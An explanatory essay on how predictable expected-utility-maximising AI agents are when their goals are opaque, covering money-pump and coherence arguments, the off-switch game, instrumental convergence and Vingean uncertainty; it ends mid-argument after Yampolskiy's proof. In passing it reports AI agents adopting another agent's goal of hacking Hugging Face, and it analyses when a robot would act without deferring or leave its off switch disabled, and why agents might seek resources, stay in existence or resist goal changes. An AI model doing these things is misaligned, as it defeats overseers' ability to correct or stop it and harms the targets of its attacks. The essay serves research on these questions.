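# How predictable are expected-utility-maximising AI agents when their goals or decision procedures are opaque?

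## What would it take to predict an expected-utility maximiser?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent that follows the theory assigns each possible outcome a number for how much it favours it, assigns each possible state of the world a probability, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of those numbers. The theory was developed in economics and philosophy as an account of human choice, and it has also long been used to model rational machines. An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a program that writes and runs code or one that steers a delivery drone.

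People who deploy an expected-utility maximiser want to predict what it will do, including in untested situations. In principle, they could calculate this if they could read its goals, its beliefs and its way of choosing. Usually they cannot, because current systems acquire their behaviour in training and no engineer writes down their goals. An agent is opaque when an outside observer has to infer what drives it from its behaviour, its training or a partial look inside.

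Beliefs matter as much as goals for predicting an expected-utility maximiser. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the example of a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, although its goal is harmless. The same work defends describing software in terms of goals and beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which one treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, from another AI agent. This counters the old objection that only the human operator has goals, because asking the operators what the agents were for would not have revealed this one.

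### The formula

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from this bet and changes two things. Utility replaces money, because an agent may care about things other than money. Credence, the agent's own degree of belief, replaces objective chance, because agents seldom know the objective chances. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

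EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*), summed over all states *s*.

Each state *s* is one way the world could be, described in as much detail as the problem needs. Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in that state, a number between 0 and 1, and its credences over all the states add up to 1. U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in state *s*. The agent calculates the sum for each available act and chooses the act with the largest sum.

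To predict an expected-utility maximiser, an observer has to know how the differences in utility between outcomes compare, but not the absolute size of each utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. This is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not the temperature.

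The claim that an AI system maximises expected utility can mean that the system contains a utility function and credences and computes with them. It can also mean only that the system's choices fit some utility function and credences, whatever happens inside it. Mathematical results called representation theorems guarantee such a fit for any agent whose preferences obey certain consistency axioms. Bales uses the weaker, as-if claim on the ground that the difference is irrelevant to prediction. That is right as long as the fit extends to the choices the observer wants to predict, which a fit to past choices alone does not guarantee.

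### Act, outcome and acceptable bounds

Suppose a self-driving car is about to set out for the mountains in rain and fog, and it can choose its own route and driving style. Predicting each turn it will take is action-level prediction, while predicting only that it will reach the destination is outcome-level prediction. The passengers also want to know whether the trip will stay within acceptable bounds, with nobody hurt. One of these predictions can succeed while another fails, since the car may arrive by a route nobody expected, or break down halfway without harming anyone.

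The trip example comes from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for forecasting measurable results, such as success and safety, rather than every step of a system's behaviour. People often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced themselves, so having to foresee every step would defeat the purpose. But an average success rate is too crude, because it doesn't show when a system is likely to fail. The paper describes six hypothetical driving systems that all perform validly 62.5% of the time. One gets worse as the road gets more winding, another as the fog thickens, and two fail in patterns too complex for a simple model to capture, if there are patterns at all. A passenger can plan around the first two by avoiding winding roads or fog, but can't do the same for the last two.

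Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw the same distinction in a 2023 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, using the example of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. An onlooker can know that AlphaGo's next move will bring it closer to winning without predicting the move. They accept that safety does not require predicting every output, but somebody still has to predict whether the system's behaviour tends to produce outcomes in a target set. That set can be modest ("humanity is not extinct"), ambitious (a permanent utopia) or narrow (the system does not lie to its operators). They conclude that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, the task of giving AI systems values that match human ones, because knowing that a system is aligned requires already knowing what it will work towards.

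Friendly behaviour is behaviour whose results stay within a set that people have specified as acceptable. The word comes from "Friendly AI", a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction published on KurzweilAI.net in May, applied the term to an AI whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length treatment released in June, defined friendliness by external behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, and explicitly not by an internal design such as a copy of human friendship instincts. According to the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the capital F marks a term of art: a Friendly AI promotes humane values and need not be good company, or even sentient. Researchers began to replace the term with "AI alignment"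 around 2015.

Which acts are friendly depends on the facts, so a behavioural definition of friendliness does not specify them. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side produces fewer. A friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side is safer. So an observer who is sure that the controller wants to save lives still cannot predict which side it will choose without knowing what it believes about accidents.

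### An agent that may ask first

An observer can be wrong about three parts of the formula: the utility function, the credences, and the decision procedure, which turns the other two into a choice. A small invented example shows how an error in each can change a forecast.

An agent can act immediately or ask for approval first. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to already having permission. Acting is worth 10 to it with permission and −20 without. Asking is worth 6 either way, since it takes time but carries no risk. The expected utility of acting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, which is less than 6, so the agent asks. The table changes one part of this example at a time.

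| Agent | Acting | Asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 − 4 = 4 | 6 | Asks |
| Outcome without permission worth 0, not −20 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 6 | Acts |
| Credence in permission 0.95, not 0.8 | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 | 6 | Acts |
| Picks the act with the best possible outcome | 10 | 6 | Acts |

The agent in the last row has the same utilities and credences as the agent in the first, but it ignores how likely the outcomes are. It is therefore not an expected-utility maximiser, and an observer who assumed it was one would predict the wrong act.

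An observer can misjudge some of these numbers and still predict the agent's choice correctly. Changing one number at a time, the agent keeps asking until its credence in permission passes 26/30, or about 0.87, and as long as the penalty for overstepping is larger than 10. An observer who puts the credence at 0.6 is badly wrong about the agent's beliefs but still predicts correctly that it will ask. Errors about the credence and the penalty can also cancel out. Suppose a second agent doesn't mind overstepping (penalty 0) and has a credence of only 0.5 in permission. Acting scores 5, so it asks, as the cautious agent does. If new evidence raises its credence to 0.8, the same as the cautious agent's, acting scores 8 and it goes ahead, while the cautious agent would still ask. An observer who mistook one agent for the other would predict correctly until that evidence arrived.

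Someone who can predict an agent's action may still be unable to predict its consequences. Suppose the agent with credence 0.95 is overconfident, and permission really exists in only 80% of such cases. Anyone who knows its utilities, credences and decision rule can predict that it will act every time. To predict that it will act without permission in 20% of cases, they also need to know how often permission exists, which the agent has misjudged.

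This example fixed the value of asking at 6. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives it from how the human will respond. In the paper's model, a robot wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. Switching off is worth 0. With the numbers from the example, and a human who always answers correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 4 for acting at once. More generally, the paper proves that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act might be good and might also be bad. An observer could then predict that the robot will defer without knowing its credences in detail.

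The result depends on how competent the robot believes the human to be. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, and the robot does better to act at once when *e* exceeds one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A robot that is certain what the human wants defers only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the robot has to estimate utilities from the human's signals about their preferences. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities. Predicting deference therefore requires some assurance that the robot has the right objective,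 remains uncertain about what serves that objective, and trusts the person it would ask.

### What the phrase "utility function" refers to

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the claim that nobody needs to predict an agent whose utility function is known to be good relies on an unclear idea of what a utility function is. They go through the things a utility function could be.

A system's utility function may be a summary of what the system actually does. On this view, rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. But then whether a system wants to hurt people depends on whether it tends to hurt people, so citing its utility function as a reason to expect good behaviour is circular. This seems right if the summary is meant to cover future behaviour. A summary of past behaviour can support a forecast by extrapolation, but how far the extrapolation can be trusted is an open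 question. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical bounds on this for agents whose behaviour is guided by a world model, an internal account of what causes what.

The utility function may instead be learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. It becomes good at this, and its trainers suppose that it values finding the square. Outside the labyrinth, it comes across some red paint and starts painting the ground, because it had learned to value red ground. Both hypotheses fit every run in the labyrinth, so the trainers had to infer which was true, and in doing so they were predicting what the robot would do elsewhere. They could have told the two apart by leaving a pot of paint in the labyrinth, but only if they had thought of that test.

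The last possibility is that engineers build the utility function in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but they dismiss the idea as a "technological fantasy". The most promising systems are trained to minimise some error measure over inputs and outputs, and they contain no hand-written utility function beyond that measure.

Their concession looks too generous. An observer who knows the exact payoffs in the approval example may still not know whether the agent will ask, because it asks at a credence of 0.8 but acts without asking at 0.95. Bales makes the general point that constraining the utilities leaves the model uninformative if the probabilities are unconstrained. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that they care about outcomes, not single acts, and that a competent agent with a good goal will mostly reach good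 outcomes. That may well be true, but then a competent agent must have mostly true beliefs, which the pizza drone lacked.

Decision theorists have a related dispute about people. Constructivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that a person's preferences define their utility function, so no further fact could reveal it. Their opponents allow other evidence, such as introspection. If the constructivist view is applied to machines, inspecting a system's internals may help to show what it would choose, but could not reveal a utility function that differs from the one its preferences define.

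### Bostrom's routes to a forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more hopeful. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is true, nobody can infer an agent's goal from its abilities alone. Yet in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that the problem of prediction "need not be intractable", even for agents so complex that they are in certain respects opaque to human analysis. He named three ways to approach it.

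One route to prediction is design competence. If designers can engineer an agent to stably pursue a goal they set, then people who know who will build it and what the builders want can predict some of its behaviour before it exists. This requires an engineered utility function, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find nowhere in present systems.

Another route to prediction is inheritance. A digital mind made by copying a human brain in fine detail might keep the motives of the person copied, and some might survive later enhancement. Bostrom advises caution because copying the brain, or later running and upgrading the copy, could easily corrupt its values. This route also doesn't apply to an agent that did not start as a copy of anyone.

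The remaining route, convergent instrumental reasons, requires the least knowledge of the agent. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so an observer may expect an agent to pursue them even without knowing its final goal. Bostrom thinks this works better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise what serves their goals.

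An observer can use design competence and inheritance mainly to infer what an agent wants, and needs other information to work out its credences and decision procedure. Convergence also provides some information about the credences. If the agent is good at finding out what works, the observer can use their own knowledge of what works as a stand-in for the agent's beliefs. This stand-in is only as good as the observer's knowledge. If the agent has found a better means than any the observer knows of, the observer may still expect it to achieve its goal, but will be wrong about how.

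## Does knowing that an agent maximises expected utility predict anything?

Bostrom's forecasts assume an agent that pursues its goals consistently. A well-known argument is meant to establish this for any sufficiently capable AI without examining its internal workings. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro sketched it in the late 2000s, Yudkowsky developed it, and Bales reconstructs it to test it. According to the argument, unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades through which it is certain to lose something it values. A capable agent won't accept such trades. The conclusion is that a capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility, and that anyone who knows this can predict something useful about it.

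Bales divides the argument into three premises. Exploitability is the claim that an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory is open to such trades. Avoidance is the claim that advanced AI will not be open to them. Informativeness is the claim that knowing an AI acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps predict its actions. He rejects all three as they stand, but thinks weaker versions may be defensible.

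### The axioms and the money pump

The axioms are about preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with the agent's probability for each. For example, leaving an umbrella at home might be a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A preference is a disposition to choose one prospect over another. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it strictly prefers A or is indifferent between the two.

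- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both.
- Transitivity: if it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C to one that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise C. This holds for every C and every *p* between 0 and 1.

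John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that his result needs further assumptions, including that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world the agent is in.

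Neither theorem contains any claim about trades or losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) complains in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers on AI safety have cited such theorems for years as if they did. Linking a broken axiom to a loss requires a separate argument, usually a money pump.

In a money-pump argument for transitivity, an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and £1. After paying for the banana, then the carrot, then the apple, it has an apple and 97p. After 33 such rounds, it has an apple and 1p.

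This pump only works on preferences that run in a circle, but transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. A commenter on Thornley's post showed how to pump this agent too. It starts with C, pays £1 to switch to B and another £1 to switch to A, and then accepts £1 to switch back to C, since it regards A and C as equally good. It has C again and is £1 poorer.

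### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

Bales thinks the literature contains exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. The closest thing to one is in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A−, which is A minus one penny, to B, then it prefers A− to every gamble between A and C. So it will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a 0.01% risk, or one a million times smaller.

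That is strange, but the agent gets something for each penny it pays, and no series of trades guarantees it a loss. Bales therefore calls this quasi-exploitation. Thornley describes the same book as giving money pumps for all the axioms, so the two seem to disagree about what counts as a money pump.

A competent AI could well have preferences like these. Bales imagines one built to promote wellbeing, which treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and will pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised it an infinite benefit for £100 might fail, because the AI would consider whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere and whether the swindler was lying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that safe AI needs to violate two of the axioms, continuity and completeness. (With non-Archimedean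 utilities, some goods are worth more than any multiple of others.)

One could keep continuity merely as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales takes seriously, or drop it, since formal models of agents exist without continuity and even without completeness. But a model with fewer axioms constrains behaviour less, so it may predict less.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. No utility function fits an agent that might choose either the egg or the album, with or without the added dollar, but always prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

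The money pump for completeness starts by offering this agent the egg. If it turns the egg down, it can then choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may turn the egg down. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may then take the egg minus a dollar, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had accepted the egg at the start. But its preferences never force it to do this. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. He proves that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices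 to earlier ones.

A commenter found a case where the policy fails. An agent turns down X for a better gamble, loses the gamble, and is then offered something slightly worse than X but better than what it now has. Under the policy, the agent must refuse. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He replied that where an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but never loses out. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* offers the example of a scientist who searches for alien life and cannot rank the search, because it might lead to anything from a Nobel prize to an invasion. This example fails because an expected-utility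 maximiser could make the same search. The egg and the album are a better example, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy can choose in ways that no utility function over those goods allows and still never give up a dollar for nothing.

Bales suspects, in a footnote, that the money pump for completeness nevertheless succeeds for his purposes. He wants to model how an AI behaves, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether it will actually decide by maximising expected utility. He doesn't elaborate, but one possible reason is that an agent that always acts consistently with its past refusals will eventually look as if it has complete preferences. Thornley grants this for an agent that has already faced a wide enough variety of choices, but says that may take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer can't tell which option the agent will choose when it first meets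 a gap in its preferences. In the discussion of his post, Thornley also wrote that he had become less convinced about assuming that an advanced AI knows its trades in advance. Without that assumption, the money pumps for transitivity regain some of their force.

### How much pressure is there to be coherent?

The argument that AI systems will avoid exploitable behaviour is that human effort, competition and eventually AI itself will make them much more capable, and exploitable systems are less capable. Bales points out that some institutions remain exploitable despite heavy competitive pressure. On a three-person company board, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, even though no member's own preferences are cyclic. Companies still use majority votes, presumably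 because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other benefits. Some evidence also suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, so greater intelligence need not bring greater coherence.

An agent also gains less from coherence than one might expect. A flaw in its preferences does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Threats, false information or a better-informed trader can still harm a perfectly coherent agent. An AI developer might do better to teach the system about financial markets than to work on making its preferences coherent.

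Coherence also has disadvantages. Calculating expected utilities over a fine-grained description of the world is computationally intractable, and *Math for AI safety* likewise calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. An incoherent AI may also not want a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing a successor that would remove this cycle by preferring A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, even though its designer prefers C.

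Agents may still tend to become more coherent. Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that they do, contrary to Shah, whose view is discussed below. For example, an agent that will buy or sell an apple for $1, and will also buy or sell one for $2, can trade away almost all its money, however much it starts with. If it cares about money at all, it has a reason to settle on one price. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that there will be some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, if it is slightly goal-directed to begin with. Bales reaches a similar conclusion, and expects the pressure to be strongest in situations that an AI meets often or in which people are likely to exploit it.

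An observer may also treat an AI as a maximiser because they have no better model of it. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a forum post about Bales's paper, gives the example of a poor chess player facing a stronger one. The stronger player is flawed and complicated, but the weaker player may have no better way to predict their moves than to expect good ones. This only helps because the weaker player already knows that the opponent wants to win.

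### A utility function for anything

An observer who knows only that an AI maximises expected utility can predict nothing about what it will do, even if exploitability and avoidance are both true and every advanced AI is such a maximiser. This is because every possible pattern of behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, as the AI researcher Daniel Dewey showed in a short proof in 2011.

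Take any agent, however foolish, and write down the rule it follows. The rule A gives the agent's next action for every possible history of past actions and observations. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one that A gives, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent follows A, it gets utility 1 in every state of the world. Its credences add up to 1, so its expected utility is Σ Cr(*s*) × 1 = 1, whatever those credences are. No history has a utility above 1, so no other course of action can do better, and any that might depart from A does worse. The agent therefore maximises expected utility by doing what it was going to do anyway.

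We can write a utility function to fit an agent that always asks for permission, one that never asks or one that asks only on Mondays. But we have to know the agent's behaviour already to write the function, so it can't help us predict that behaviour.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses a similar construction, which gives the agent 1 unit of utility for each step at which it follows its rule. This works only if the agent never stops. If the rule tells the agent to switch itself off at step three, it gets 3 units by obeying, but it could get more in total by disobeying and continuing to run. Dewey's version avoids this problem because a single departure from the rule reduces the utility of the whole history to 0.

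Shah gives three examples of agents that fit the theory: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and one that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each maximises some utility function, and nobody can exploit any of them, yet none seems to be trying to achieve anything. The usual worries about expected-utility maximisers, for example that they will seek resources or resist changes to their goals, are worries about goal-directed agents in particular. Shah agrees that people may well build goal-directed AI, but he denies that goal-directedness follows from intelligence or from the theorems.

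What an observer predicts depends on which utility function they choose, as an exchange under Shah's essay shows. A reader objected that the twitching robot could be dangerous, because a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would try to prevent its own breakdown and might seize resources to do so. Shah answered that his robot wasn't trying to maximise twitching. One could build it by connecting a random number generator to some motors. Shah's robot and the reader's may behave identically while they are working. An observer who uses the utility function "as many twitches as possible" would predict that the robot will defend itself, while one who uses Dewey's utility function would predict only that it will keep following its rule.

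### Restricting what utility may depend on

Bales concludes that an expected-utility model is informative only if we limit the utility functions an AI might have, and that these limits must be plausible for real AI systems. One proposed limit is that utility depends only on the final state of the world, not on how the world got there.

Suppose an agent has an apple and £1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for an orange, then another penny to swap back. It ends with an apple and 98p, when it could have kept the apple and £1. If its utility depends only on its final holdings, and it prefers more money to less, it can't have been maximising utility if it foresaw both swaps. But if its utility can depend on the whole history, both swaps may maximise utility, because it may value having held an orange for a while. Similarly, a tourist who pays for a train to the coast and back ends the day at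 home with less money, but we wouldn't say they had been exploited.

The restriction gives expected utility theory something to rule out. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If utility depends only on the money, their first choice implies that

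0.11 × U(£1m) > 0.10 × U(£5m) + 0.01 × U(£0),

and their second choice implies the reverse. No utility function over sums of money fits both. But if getting nothing after passing up a certain million counts as a different outcome from simply getting nothing, the contradiction disappears.

If the outcomes are fixed, the theory can also yield predictions without exact numbers. Suppose an observer knows only that the agent in the earlier example, which may act immediately or ask for approval, would rather act with permission than without, and that asking is worth the same to it either way. If the observer sees it ask once, when its credence in permission is 0.8, they can predict that it must also ask at 0.7. This prediction no longer follows if the agent's utility can depend on anything else, such as how often it has already asked.

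But no theorem requires an AI to care only about final states, and Shah says that such a utility function can't capture everything people care about. People want promises kept and trials conducted fairly, whatever the result. The restriction to final states also leaves many behaviours possible. A utility function over bank balances could rate £1.01 far above both £1 and £1.02. An agent with that utility function and £1.02 in the bank would pay a penny to swap an apple for an orange and back. To rule out such trades, an observer also has to know that the agent prefers more money to less.

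Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggests requiring the utility function to be simple, meaning that it has a short description. She argues that describing a system in terms of goals is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what the system does. This requirement handles Shah's examples well. "It tries to win at chess" is far shorter than a list of all the moves a chess program would make. Dewey's utility function for the random table is as long as the table itself, and "it twitches" is already as short as any goal for the twitching robot. Agents with large random tables are also physically impossible, because a table with an entry for every history would not fit in the universe. Shah expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

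Preferring simple utility functions narrows the choice but may not settle it. In Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's essay, a robot in a labyrinth could have been seeking the red square or red ground, and both goals take only a few words to describe.

### The 2026 dispute over training

In 2026 Yudkowsky replied to Shah's argument that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles. Evolution also selected against such strategies in animals, which is why in daily life they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. One can always invent a preference for trading cherries for bananas, bananas for apples, and apples for cherries again, but he thought this irrelevant because training would not produce an agent like that.

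His critics accepted most of this but denied that it rescued the original argument, which they divided into two steps. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the worrying ways. On their view, coherence arguments support only the second step. Yudkowsky's claim about training supports the first, and it is a prediction about what AI developers will do. The prediction is not far-fetched, because developers already train models on tasks where a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Others replied that "coherence arguments" had always meant a wide family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, but this is a disagreement about what the term covers.

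One critic illustrated the gap with a class of high-school students who play a pretend stock market. The students want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care how much money they end up with, so they leave many obvious opportunities for profit. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that traders who cared about it would then dominate the market. The critic conceded this for markets, but said that in AI the whole question is whether the system cares almost exclusively about future outcomes.

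The students' answer to that question would determine nearly everything about how they trade, and knowing that they were coherent would add little. The critics seem right about this. If we know that a system was trained at length on final results, we can expect it to avoid pointless round trips, based on what the training rewarded. Once its outcomes are known, the axioms help predict how the system will weigh risks.

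Some people who find Yudkowsky's view convincing don't expect AIs to have utility functions over final states. One defender expects smart AIs to optimise over whole trajectories of the universe, and means this as a claim about how they will think, not just that their behaviour will fit some utility function. That would avoid Dewey's construction, because a system can't choose its actions by computing with a utility function that merely records what it was going to do. But an observer can't directly check whether an opaque agent thinks this way.

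We also cannot be sure from an agent's training which outcomes it will care about. *Math for AI safety* notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, which explicitly encodes an objective. But the trained agent might not adopt that objective. The same work says a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

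## If the goal is known, can a more capable agent's actions be foreseen?

Suppose researchers had such a theory, and an observer could work out an agent's utility function from its training. If the agent is better than the observer at achieving its goal, the observer will often still not know what the agent will do next.

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers knew its goal, because they had built it to win at chess, but they couldn't predict its moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Yet the programmers could reasonably expect it to beat most opponents.

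Vingean uncertainty means being less confident about an agent's exact actions but more confident about their result. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

### Twenty moves and one result

Information theory measures the uncertainty in a forecast in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. A forecast that gives the possibilities probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on has an uncertainty of

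H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a probability of 5%, the observer's uncertainty about the move, measured as entropy H, is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If the observer is also 99% sure that Deep Blue will win, the uncertainty about the result is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. Over 40 such moves, the uncertainty about the moves adds up to about 173 bits, while the uncertainty about the result is still 0.08 bits. A decent player could rule out some obviously bad moves and so do better than 5% per move, but the gap would remain large.

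Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a hypothetical program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, it is probably better than the best move the observer could see, so the observer should expect to lose sooner. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

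An observer can expect Deep Blue to win without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine who wins. With unlimited computing power, the observer could work out the forecast of the result from a forecast of the moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains that the rules of chess determine every possible game, but nobody can examine them all. The observer therefore can't use their belief that Deep Blue plays well to get better odds on particular moves.

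A predictable result is not in itself a sign of intelligence. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), a reader pointed out that you can also be confident of beating an opponent that moves at random. An observer who is 99% sure of beating RandomBlue also has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the result. Another reader imagined asking Kasparov to supply the probabilities. A program that moved at random according to Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves would be a very strong player. The contrast between the two programs therefore partly reflects how little the observer knows about chess.

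### What the passenger has to know

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. These correspond to the utility function, the decision procedure and the credences, so he needs all three parts of the formula even to predict the outcome, though in much less detail than he would need to predict the turns. For example, he needs to know that his friend knows enough of the streets, but not which ones.

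The friend need not be cleverer than the passenger. A commenter compared the trip to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A thermostat has almost no intelligence, and its actions are hard to predict because we don't know the circumstances it will respond to. More information would solve that problem, but it wouldn't make Deep Blue's moves predictable, because they are hard to predict even when we can see the whole board.

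Competence is also relative to the opposition. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would make the same guess about either player's next move. He still expects Kasparov to win because he knows Kasparov is the better player. If Kasparov played someone equally strong, Yudkowsky could no longer predict the winner from knowing that both players wanted to win.

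### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn the observation about Deep Blue into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, calls an intelligent system unpredictable if we can't "precisely and consistently" foresee which particular steps it will choose in pursuit of its goals, even when we know what those goals are. His proof is by contradiction:

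1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that a person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. Then that person can make the same decisions.
4. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

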